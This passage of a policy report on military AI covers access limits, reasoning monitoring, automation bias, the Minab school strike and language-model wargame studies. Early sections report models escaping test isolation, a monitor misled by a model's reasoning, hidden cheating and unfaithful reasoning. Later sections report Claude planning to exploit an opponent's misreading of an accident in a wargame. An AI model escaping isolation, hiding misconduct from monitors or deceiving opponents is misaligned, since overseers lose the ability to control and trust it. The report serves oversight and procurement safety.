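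That is reassuring for a defence ministry about staff who use a chatbot to write reports, but not about a cyber command, which would routinely give such instructions and might need a version without the commercial safeguards. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reports that the Army's agents now do specialised cyber work under human supervision and that commanders decide which risks to leave to the agents.

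### Limiting access and requiring approval

Giving a model only the access its task requires guards against both misalignment and hostile instructions in documents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. An agent that plans supply routes needs to read stock levels, but it does not need to change them, send email or see targeting files. Before relying on the isolation, the department should itself try to break it, since OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Monitoring software should run under an account the agent has no permission to alter.

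CNAS expects pressure to loosen these limits as models improve, because an analyst's assistant is more useful with more data and a cyber agent is more effective on the open internet. It considers irreversible damage the gravest risk. For example, a model could copy itself to outside computers, or help train and evaluate its successor and pass on its own faults. Buyers can prevent a model from accessing its own files and from approving its successor.

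When a task needs wider access, a person should approve each irreversible step, such as deleting records, sending a message outside the organisation or passing a target to a weapon. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions because OpenAI's automatic monitoring can miss problems. The guide adds that an action may be complete before the system raises a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. Coverage also depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. One connection method gets monitoring and automatic stopping, another gets only alerts, and a third is not covered. A contract that requires only "monitoring" would not specify which of these the buyer gets.

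### Keeping the reasoning readable

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to buy only decision-support systems whose reasoning people can read, and to make suppliers declare how far that reasoning can explain the system's output. They also want the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, but this is much harder to establish. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model's written statements were sometimes more confident than the internal activity that produced them.

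A test of Anthropic's own monitoring shows that a model's written reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. The monitor, another Claude model, read the logs of the incidents and flagged suspicious actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, from which it concluded that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But it raised an alarm about the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. It would make sense to have monitors judge each log twice, with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either check raises an alarm.

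CNAS warns buyers against punishing suppliers for what the records of a model's reasoning reveal. If a ministry rejects every model whose reasoning mentions cheating, developers can satisfy it by training models to leave cheating out of their reasoning, and the cheating may continue. Buyers would do better to ask how often a model cheats and use the records to help find out.

Buyers who require readable reasoning may also have to accept weaker performance. The Next Web cites a report that OpenAI's Astra performs better while obscuring more of its internal processes. A ministry might accept less readable reasoning in a model that drafts letters. But if the model recommends targets, an investigator would need a record of its reasoning after a bad strike, and better performance may not be worth losing that record.

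### Realistic tests and independent checks

Both think-tank papers call for test ranges that imitate real military systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want them to include time pressure and situations that could escalate. Anthropic's experience suggests adding tasks that nobody can complete within the rules, where the model should stop and report the obstacle. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The range also needs strict isolation, because all four of Anthropic's incidents began as safety tests. CNAS also recommends exercises that assume the model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would contain it.

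Even good tests will miss some faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a model study how users respond, to find failures the laboratory did not foresee. On a secret network, the supplier presumably cannot see those conversations, so the department would have to do this itself.

CNAS advises agencies with sensitive uses to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one developer's model can check the other's and a fault in a single model does not affect everything. The benefit depends on how much the models differ in what they miss. If one checker misses 10% of harmful actions and a second, independent one also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, because the two learned from similar data, 6% get past both. The widely differing cheating rates that Gray Swan reported suggest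 that developers' methods produce different behaviour, but they are not evidence that the models overlook different things. That overlap should be measured on the buyer's own tasks. A second supplier also means a second set of updates to test.

Outside evaluators are as useful for commercial models as for weapons. Anthropic found and published its own incidents, but judged them more mildly at first than it did later. It has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examine the records and question its staff, initially for eight weeks. A defence buyer could write similar access into a contract before an incident occurs, when the buyer has more bargaining power.

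CNAS's most ambitious proposal is to use cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove claims about its training data and procedures without publishing them. A buyer might ask for proof that particular data were left out, or that the supplier did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning. CNAS accepts that it is still difficult to adapt these methods to such broad questions while protecting trade secrets. Verified records would also leave much unexplained. Anthropic had complete access to its own training records and still could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

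## Operating the system: human checks, monitoring and incident investigation

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person checking the system's output before anything irreversible happens. That person can stop a mistake only if they have time and something to check the output against. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets, so human checks on decision-support systems depend heavily on how each command organises the work.

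### Why people approve bad advice

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems when the software raises no alarm. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to flag, while students with just the instruments noticed 97%. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the aid.

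In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to perform a military task, identifying aircraft, and offered some of them advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers made the adviser sound. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effects may differ in size for officers in a command post. But the pattern suggests that short training courses might teach staff just enough to turn mild distrust of AI into overconfidence.

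Skill can fade as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop. An analyst who spends a year approving an AI's lists might similarly get worse at building one from raw pictures, and might not notice until the network went down and the AI was unavailable.

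Software also narrows the choices before anyone checks them. An officer who receives three ranked plans can reject them all but may never think of a fourth. In the launcher example, the analyst could discard the 495 false alarms, but the software never showed the five launchers it missed. Staff can guard against this by writing down their own options for a sample of cases before they look at the software's, which also keeps them in practice.

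### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can select and engage targets with little human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot crews' trust in the system was only one of the causes, though people often cite the two cases as examples of automation bias.

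The software was wrong both times. In the first case, it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the criteria for this classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed too. In the second case, the software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

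The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, which made these errors harder to catch. The battery that hit the Tornado was also missing some of its communications equipment, which had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could not easily compare its picture of the airspace with anyone else's.

The crew that fired on the Tornado believed it was under attack and did roughly what its training prescribed, though the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The F/A-18 case involved a clearer human mistake. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

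Patriot crews also had few real targets. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew trained for mass missile attacks would have had little reason to expect such a high share of false alarms.

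Distrusting software more would not have prevented every failure, because crews also make mistakes. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Crews need a second source of information to judge whether the system or their own reading is wrong.

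### How much time a check gets

If *n* reviewers each work *h* hours a day and have to clear *T* targets, the time for each one is:

minutes per target = 60*nh* / *T*

Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes a day between them. That allows 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day, or 2.9 minutes for 5,000. The actual time would be shorter, because these figures leave none for meals or briefings. Requiring two people to check each target would halve the time each reviewer could spend on it.

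According to Klare (2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), the United States used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons in the 2026 campaign against Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and officials later put it at 13,000 over 38 days.

| Period | Targets a day | Minutes per target for 20 reviewers |
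|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| First 12 days | about 460 | 31 |
| First 38 days | about 340 | 42 |
| Invented faster campaign | 5,000 | 2.9 |

The last column shows the workload for an imaginary team of 20, because the number of people who reviewed targets for US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, is not public and may have been much larger. The New York Times (2026) reported that two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with such commands. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that staff also choose fixed targets long in advance and normally look at them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the imaginary team had two days for the first 1,000 targets, it could spend almost 29 minutes on each.

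Whether that is enough depends on what the check involves. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to compare a new satellite picture with an old one, 5 to search public sources and 15 to find a second piece of intelligence. At half an hour per target, 20 reviewers can clear 480 targets a day, and clearing 1,000 would take 42. A commander with only 20 reviewers can still prioritise. If 200 of the 1,000 targets have old records, reviewers can spend the full half-hour on each of those and 10.5 minutes on each of the others.

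### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation that human review had become a formality comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

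If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not the militants the army was looking for. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts and spending 20 seconds on each name could have gone through the whole list in a day. Checking only that a target is male would catch few of the errors, because nearly all the wrongly marked people were presumably male too.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its records. The denial is also open to dispute because a database that combines sources can still produce a ranking. A log of how long each reviewer spent on each name, and what they looked at, would settle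 the most important question, which is whether analysts examined each target independently.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Within two weeks, a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times. The Department of Defense has not published the findings, so this account relies mostly on officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

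Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has the best-supported figure because its researchers matched names across many sources. They identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same two numbers. In April, the county prosecutor lowered an earlier Iranian count of 168 to 156. Iranian officials had told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, while CNN reported that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

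The building that housed the Iranian girls' school once belonged to an adjoining Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that a fence had separated the two by 2016. Later pictures show public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military, and Central Command officers used its data to create the coordinates for the strike. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two further sources who said the intelligence appeared to be out of date.

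An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation in the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

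Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated alerts in the target-development software to re-verify old intelligence.

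According to ProPublica, the Pentagon set up a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, with about 200 people whose work included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had since cut the staff to fewer than 20, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary by a commentator hostile to the Trump administration, relays Bloomberg's finding that no such specialist reviewed the site.

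The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a missile that had missed the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That is consistent with a wrong label in the target record. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits that explanation less well, because it would mean someone had looked at the target recently, so an old record couldn't be the whole explanation. The mission judged the failure to verify the target reckless, not merely negligent. The White House and State Department dismissed its report.

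### What is known about AI's part

Investigators considered early on whether AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. None of the reports described here connects Claude to the school.

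Bloomberg's later sources gave AI a larger role. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. According to Erfan's account, some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. In Skitka and colleagues' terms, they missed a problem because the aid did not alert them to it.

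Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, though this does not mean Palantir had promised one before the strike.

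The second account deserves more weight than the first because its sources had seen more of the investigation, but the sources for both are anonymous. Nobody has reported that Maven misread an image, so its poor accuracy at recognising objects in an earlier comparison with analysts may have had nothing to do with the strike. Nobody has reported that software ordered the strike either. It is not publicly known how highly Maven ranked the site, what the reviewers saw on their screens or how long they looked. According to The Decoder, it is also unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind each target.

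The reports also differ on whether software warned that the data was old. CNN's sources say it did and commanders went ahead. Bloomberg's sources say staff relied on Maven for such warnings and it gave none. Both accounts can be true if the warnings were in a different program from the one staff were using, or if senior officers dismissed them before other staff saw the list. To prevent a repeat, software engineers can add a warning if it was missing, but if commanders were free to ignore one, the rules on who may override it need to change.

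### A data failure or a failure of speed

Albergotti argues that people caused the disaster, since they built the target list over many years and missed public evidence of the school. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than an analyst, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. A bombing that took place long before Maven gives his argument some support. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had supplied wrong targeting data, based partly on outdated maps. Military planners assumed the agency had checked the site.

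The opposing view is that automation carried an old error into a strike faster than people could check it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Albergotti that relying too much on machine output risks "short-circuiting critical human review". But he also told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both views can be right. If a share *e* of the *T* target records is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then:

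wrong strikes = *T* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

If 2% of the records are wrong, a command that strikes 50 targets a day has one wrong record to find each day. If its reviewers have time to catch 95% of errors, it will make a wrong strike about once every 20 days. A command that strikes 1,000 targets a day has 20 wrong records to find, and if its hurried reviewers catch only half of them, it will make ten wrong strikes a day. That is 200 times as many wrong strikes from 20 times as many targets. Over the same 1,000 targets, the slower command would make one wrong strike instead of ten. If the records had no errors, neither command would make any wrong strikes, however fast it worked.

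The dispute over Minab is therefore about whether a slower campaign would have caught this error. Staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the record, so more time alone might not have helped. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed warnings because they were in a hurry, which is strong evidence that haste mattered. How much of that haste AI caused is less certain. People ordered the large opening attack, but without software that could prepare target lists in minutes, they might have had to accept a smaller one.

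### Before a strike

The first safeguard is to show where each recommendation came from and how old the data are. The display should give the date of the oldest fact the decision depends on, because a record edited last month to correct a postal address may still rely on a picture from 2013 to classify the building as military. At Minab, this would have shown reviewers that the evidence for the label was older than the fence. But if CNN is right, commanders already had warnings of this kind. The software should therefore withhold an old target from the strike list until someone verifies it, and an officer who overrides the block should have to sign and give a reason.

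The second is independent confirmation, which must use evidence from outside the record under review. If Maven took the label from the DIA's record, its recommendation and the DIA's label count as one source. A recent satellite picture and a search of public sources would both have been independent. The picture would probably have shown the playground, and the search would probably have found the school, which had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Independent confirmation is the step most likely to have saved the school. It also follows from the law of war, which, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out, requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

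Some targets move before they can be confirmed. A half-hour check is too slow for a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. But there is usually time to check a building that has stood in the same place for years, and saving time on launchers doesn't justify skipping that check.

Training should include the system's known failures. Instructors can hide out-of-date records in an exercise and count how many the reviewers find. If a team finds 12 of 20, its estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few records the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Reviewers should also practise with an aid that sometimes fails to raise an alarm when it should. Such an exercise could have shown Central Command's staff that Maven did not check for old intelligence, and they might then have looked for it themselves.

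### While the system runs

For each target, a log should record the software version, the records and images the system used, its recommendation and ranking, what the reviewer saw and for how long, every warning, and the name of anyone who dismissed one. After the Minab strike, such a log would have let investigators answer most of the open questions about Maven within hours, though it would not have prevented the strike by itself.

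Commanders can also use logs during a war to monitor human review. If the typical review falls from 15 minutes to 20 seconds, the check has become a formality. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If reviewers normally reject 40 targets in 1,000 and the number drops to five, either the lists have improved or reviewers are checking less carefully. Supervisors can find out which by adding a few records they know to be wrong and seeing whether reviewers reject them. They need a reliable way to remove these records before anyone fires.

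Drift is a gradual change that makes a system less accurate, and staff usually look for it in the software's error rate or in the pictures it receives. Neither would have revealed the problem at Minab, where the database did not reflect changes in the town. A command should also track the age of its data, for example as the share of targets that nobody has verified in the past two years, and report that figure alongside the number of targets. A high figure before 28 February would have shown planners how much work the list needed before they could use it safely, although it would not have identified the school.

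Thresholds for suspension are most useful when officials set them before a war, while nobody is under pressure to keep using the system. Suppose a command will accept one wrong target in 1,000. If the system's true error rate were that low, two or more wrong targets among the first 200 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so finding two would be a good reason to stop and investigate. This only works if the command checks what it hit, because wrong targets that it doesn't find won't count towards the threshold.

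A threshold of this kind could not have saved the school, because the strike came on the first day, but a limit on reviewers' workload could have. If Central Command had agreed never to approve more targets than its reviewers could confirm, it would have had to add reviewers or reduce the opening attack. After the strike, a rule suspending all targets with the same kind of record after any confirmed hit on a school could have protected other sites. According to Bloomberg's sources, some officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The suspension should be narrow, because switching off missile defence when a target database is out of date would put more people in danger.

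### After something goes wrong

Investigators should first preserve the evidence before an update overwrites it. They need copies of the software and its settings, the logs, and the target record as it was at the time of the strike. They also need to interview the staff early. Someone outside the command that ordered the strike should hold the copies. In the Minab case, this would let investigators run Maven again on the same data to see whether it recommends the school as a target, and whether Palantir's new function would have flagged it.

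The actual response shows that keeping evidence is of limited use if few people may see it. Cohen reports that within a week analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. The third stage, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from a separate investigation. A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that an independent body had to carry it out because several agencies might share the blame.

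The need for independence justifies keeping the DIA from judging its own records, but it doesn't justify withholding the lessons from units that were still carrying out strikes. Militaries already separate prevention from accountability when aircraft crash. The US Air Force, for example, runs one investigation to prevent further accidents and another that can support legal action. In the first week after Minab, every targeting team could have received a one-page notice to recheck buildings that used to be part of a military compound. The notice would not have needed to name anyone or wait for a final report.

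The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections, and by late that month the department had not announced a release date. The delay also affects other users of the software, such as Poland, which has bought Maven and may keep target records with similar gaps. A report that left out secret sources could still show them which checks failed. AI companies have benefited from such disclosure. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had reported one.

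## Preventing accidental escalation between opposing forces

A military can test, secure and supervise its own AI systems, but it cannot test them against the opposing systems they will meet in a crisis. Even when both sides' systems work as designed, their interaction can turn a small incident into a large one before anyone on either side has time to intervene.

### How two well-designed systems can fail together

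Suppose two countries, A and B, have defences that respond automatically to each other's actions. Let *a* be the strength of A's response as a multiple of the action it detected, and *b* the same for B. An exchange consists of one response from each side, and it multiplies the size of the incident by *ab*:

size after *n* exchanges = starting size × (*ab*)ⁿ

A's engineers set *a* at 1.5 because they expect a firm response to make an intruder back off. In their simulator, the opponent answers at half strength, so each exchange multiplies the incident by 0.75, and after five exchanges it has shrunk to about a quarter of its starting size. B's engineers make the same choices and get the same result. But when the two real systems meet, each exchange multiplies the incident by 2.25. At four seconds an exchange, it grows to 58 times its starting size in five exchanges, or 20 seconds.

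Each team's simulator was wrong about the other side, and neither team could have corrected its own, because countries don't share their air-defence software with their enemies. They can observe each other in peacetime, but a force may change its settings when war looks likely. Real responses also can't be reduced to one number, so the formula shows only that the danger depends on *a* and *b* together, and each side knows only its own value.

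### A crisis step by step

In this invented example, two countries called North and South patrol the same strait with ships and drones.

| Time | What happens | What the other side can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Glare makes South's software classify a turning surveillance drone from North as an attacker | Nothing |
| 2 seconds | South's ship automatically jams the drone's radio link and aims its targeting radar at it | Jamming and a radar lock, which often come before a shot |
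| 6 seconds | The drone has lost its link, so it flies straight back to its own ship, which takes it towards South's | A drone that keeps coming after a warning |
| 10 seconds | North's network responds to the radar lock by launching six more drones to watch | Seven aircraft approaching |
| 18 seconds | South's ship automatically shoots down the nearest drone | An attack on an unarmed aircraft |

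Only the first step was an error, and it may have been within the error rate that South had accepted for its software. A minute later, both commanders receive reports that are accurate but omit the glare. North's commander reads of jamming, a radar lock and a shot, which is how a planned attack would begin. South's commander reads that a drone ignored a warning and six more joined it. Each infers that the other side means to fight and asks for permission to strike first.

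Opposing forces can escalate by accident even when people make the final decision and have hours to do it, if those people rely on a false account of the other side's intentions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can speed up this kind of escalation, worsen people's blind spots and flood leaders with information.

The last step is the least certain. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. Nobody had died, and he had time to reconsider. Losing a drone may well be easier to accept than losing a crew, so the danger of escalation is greatest if the automatic exchange kills people before it stops.

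### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems amplifying one another comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment firm had started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the stock market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

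High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised volume although few new buyers had arrived, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. If each contract it sold led to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09*m*. Once *m* was above about 11, each contract sold would lead the program to sell more than one other, so its sales could keep growing.

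The exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares that had been made at absurd prices. People still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had helped to cause it.

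Each trading program followed its owner's instructions, as did most of the systems in the strait. But the traders all used an exchange that could stop everyone at once. Exchanges could also cancel trades, and regulators could demand records from every firm. No one can stop two opposing forces at once or cancel a missile strike, and North would never see South's log of the glare.

The analogy exaggerates the danger in one respect. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to move, which gives people more time than they had on the exchange. The analogy fits cyber operations and jamming better, because those can take effect almost at once.

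### Three routes to escalation

Technical faults cause wars only when they combine with human judgement and strategic pressure. In a policy brief on military decision-making, CSET describes three ways this could happen.

Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody intended. It could happen when an offensive operation that uses AI, or one that interferes with an opponent's AI, fails in an unforeseen way. For instance, South might secretly corrupt the data that North's sonar software learns from, so that the software overlooks South's submarines. South can't test this on the real software, so it might not foresee that the corrupted data also makes the software label fishing boats as submarines. North might then sink a fishing boat.

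Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders act deliberately but do not expect the other side to see the act as an escalation. CSET is concerned that AI could give leaders wrong information if it is insecure, badly trained or used for an unsuitable problem. North's launch of six surveillance drones is a small example.

A country might escalate deliberately if it discovers that someone has broken into one of its AI systems. Suppose it finds an intruder in its missile-warning software during a crisis and can't tell what the intruder changed or whether the software would still detect an attack. If its leaders already expect war, they may prefer to strike while they know their weapons work, even if the intruder was only spying.

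CSET sees a dilemma in all three scenarios. Leaders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it makes them uncertain whether it will fail. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to get better evidence by having language models play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each, for a total of 150 simulations.

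All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant fall in escalation later, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's choices and about 7% of the choices made by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one player reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent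 reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, so a test without one would have made it look much safer. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight.

Payne's game also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the player who had made the move knew that the change was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Players did not always try to correct an opponent's belief that an accident was deliberate. Claude reasoned that one such misunderstanding, over an accident of its own, could provide cover for nuclear threats.

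The 95% figure appears to count every game that reached the tactical level or higher, and the higher levels include threats. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The player who chooses the more extreme action also gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so the results may show how models play when the rules reward escalation.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers and write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell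 whether the goal or the models' training causes escalation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

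The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24%.

Part of the gap between this study and Payne's comes from what they counted. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. That is still only about half of Payne's 95%, so the rules, the goals and the opponent probably mattered too. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap.

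### What the games say about advice to commanders

In a wargame, the model's choices are carried out automatically, whereas a real commander can reject its advice. Wargames are therefore weak evidence of how often AI would lead to a nuclear strike, but better evidence of which options a model might give a commander. A staff officer who asks a model for options once may get a nuclear threat that would not have appeared if they had asked again. Asking five times and showing the commander all the answers would at least reveal how they differ.

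Staff may also use models to predict what an opponent will do. When Jensen and colleagues asked for advice to North Korea, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time, compared with 10% when the advice was for the United States. The study doesn't establish whether the gap reflects real differences in policy or comes from the models' training. An officer who used such a model to read an opponent's intentions could repeat the mistake the commanders made in the strait.

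Few studies compare AI models with people in wargames. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the second half, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4o matched them on only nine. The models preferred to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, so they were not simply more aggressive. But they failed to represent different personalities, and their simulated teams of "pacifists" behaved much like their teams of "aggressive sociopaths". Nobody has published a comparable test of current models.

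In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict such advice are premature because users can make models more restrained. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from Mistral. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions.

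These are large effects for such simple changes. But the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and in Payne's games opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint. Less random answers are also not always more restrained. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

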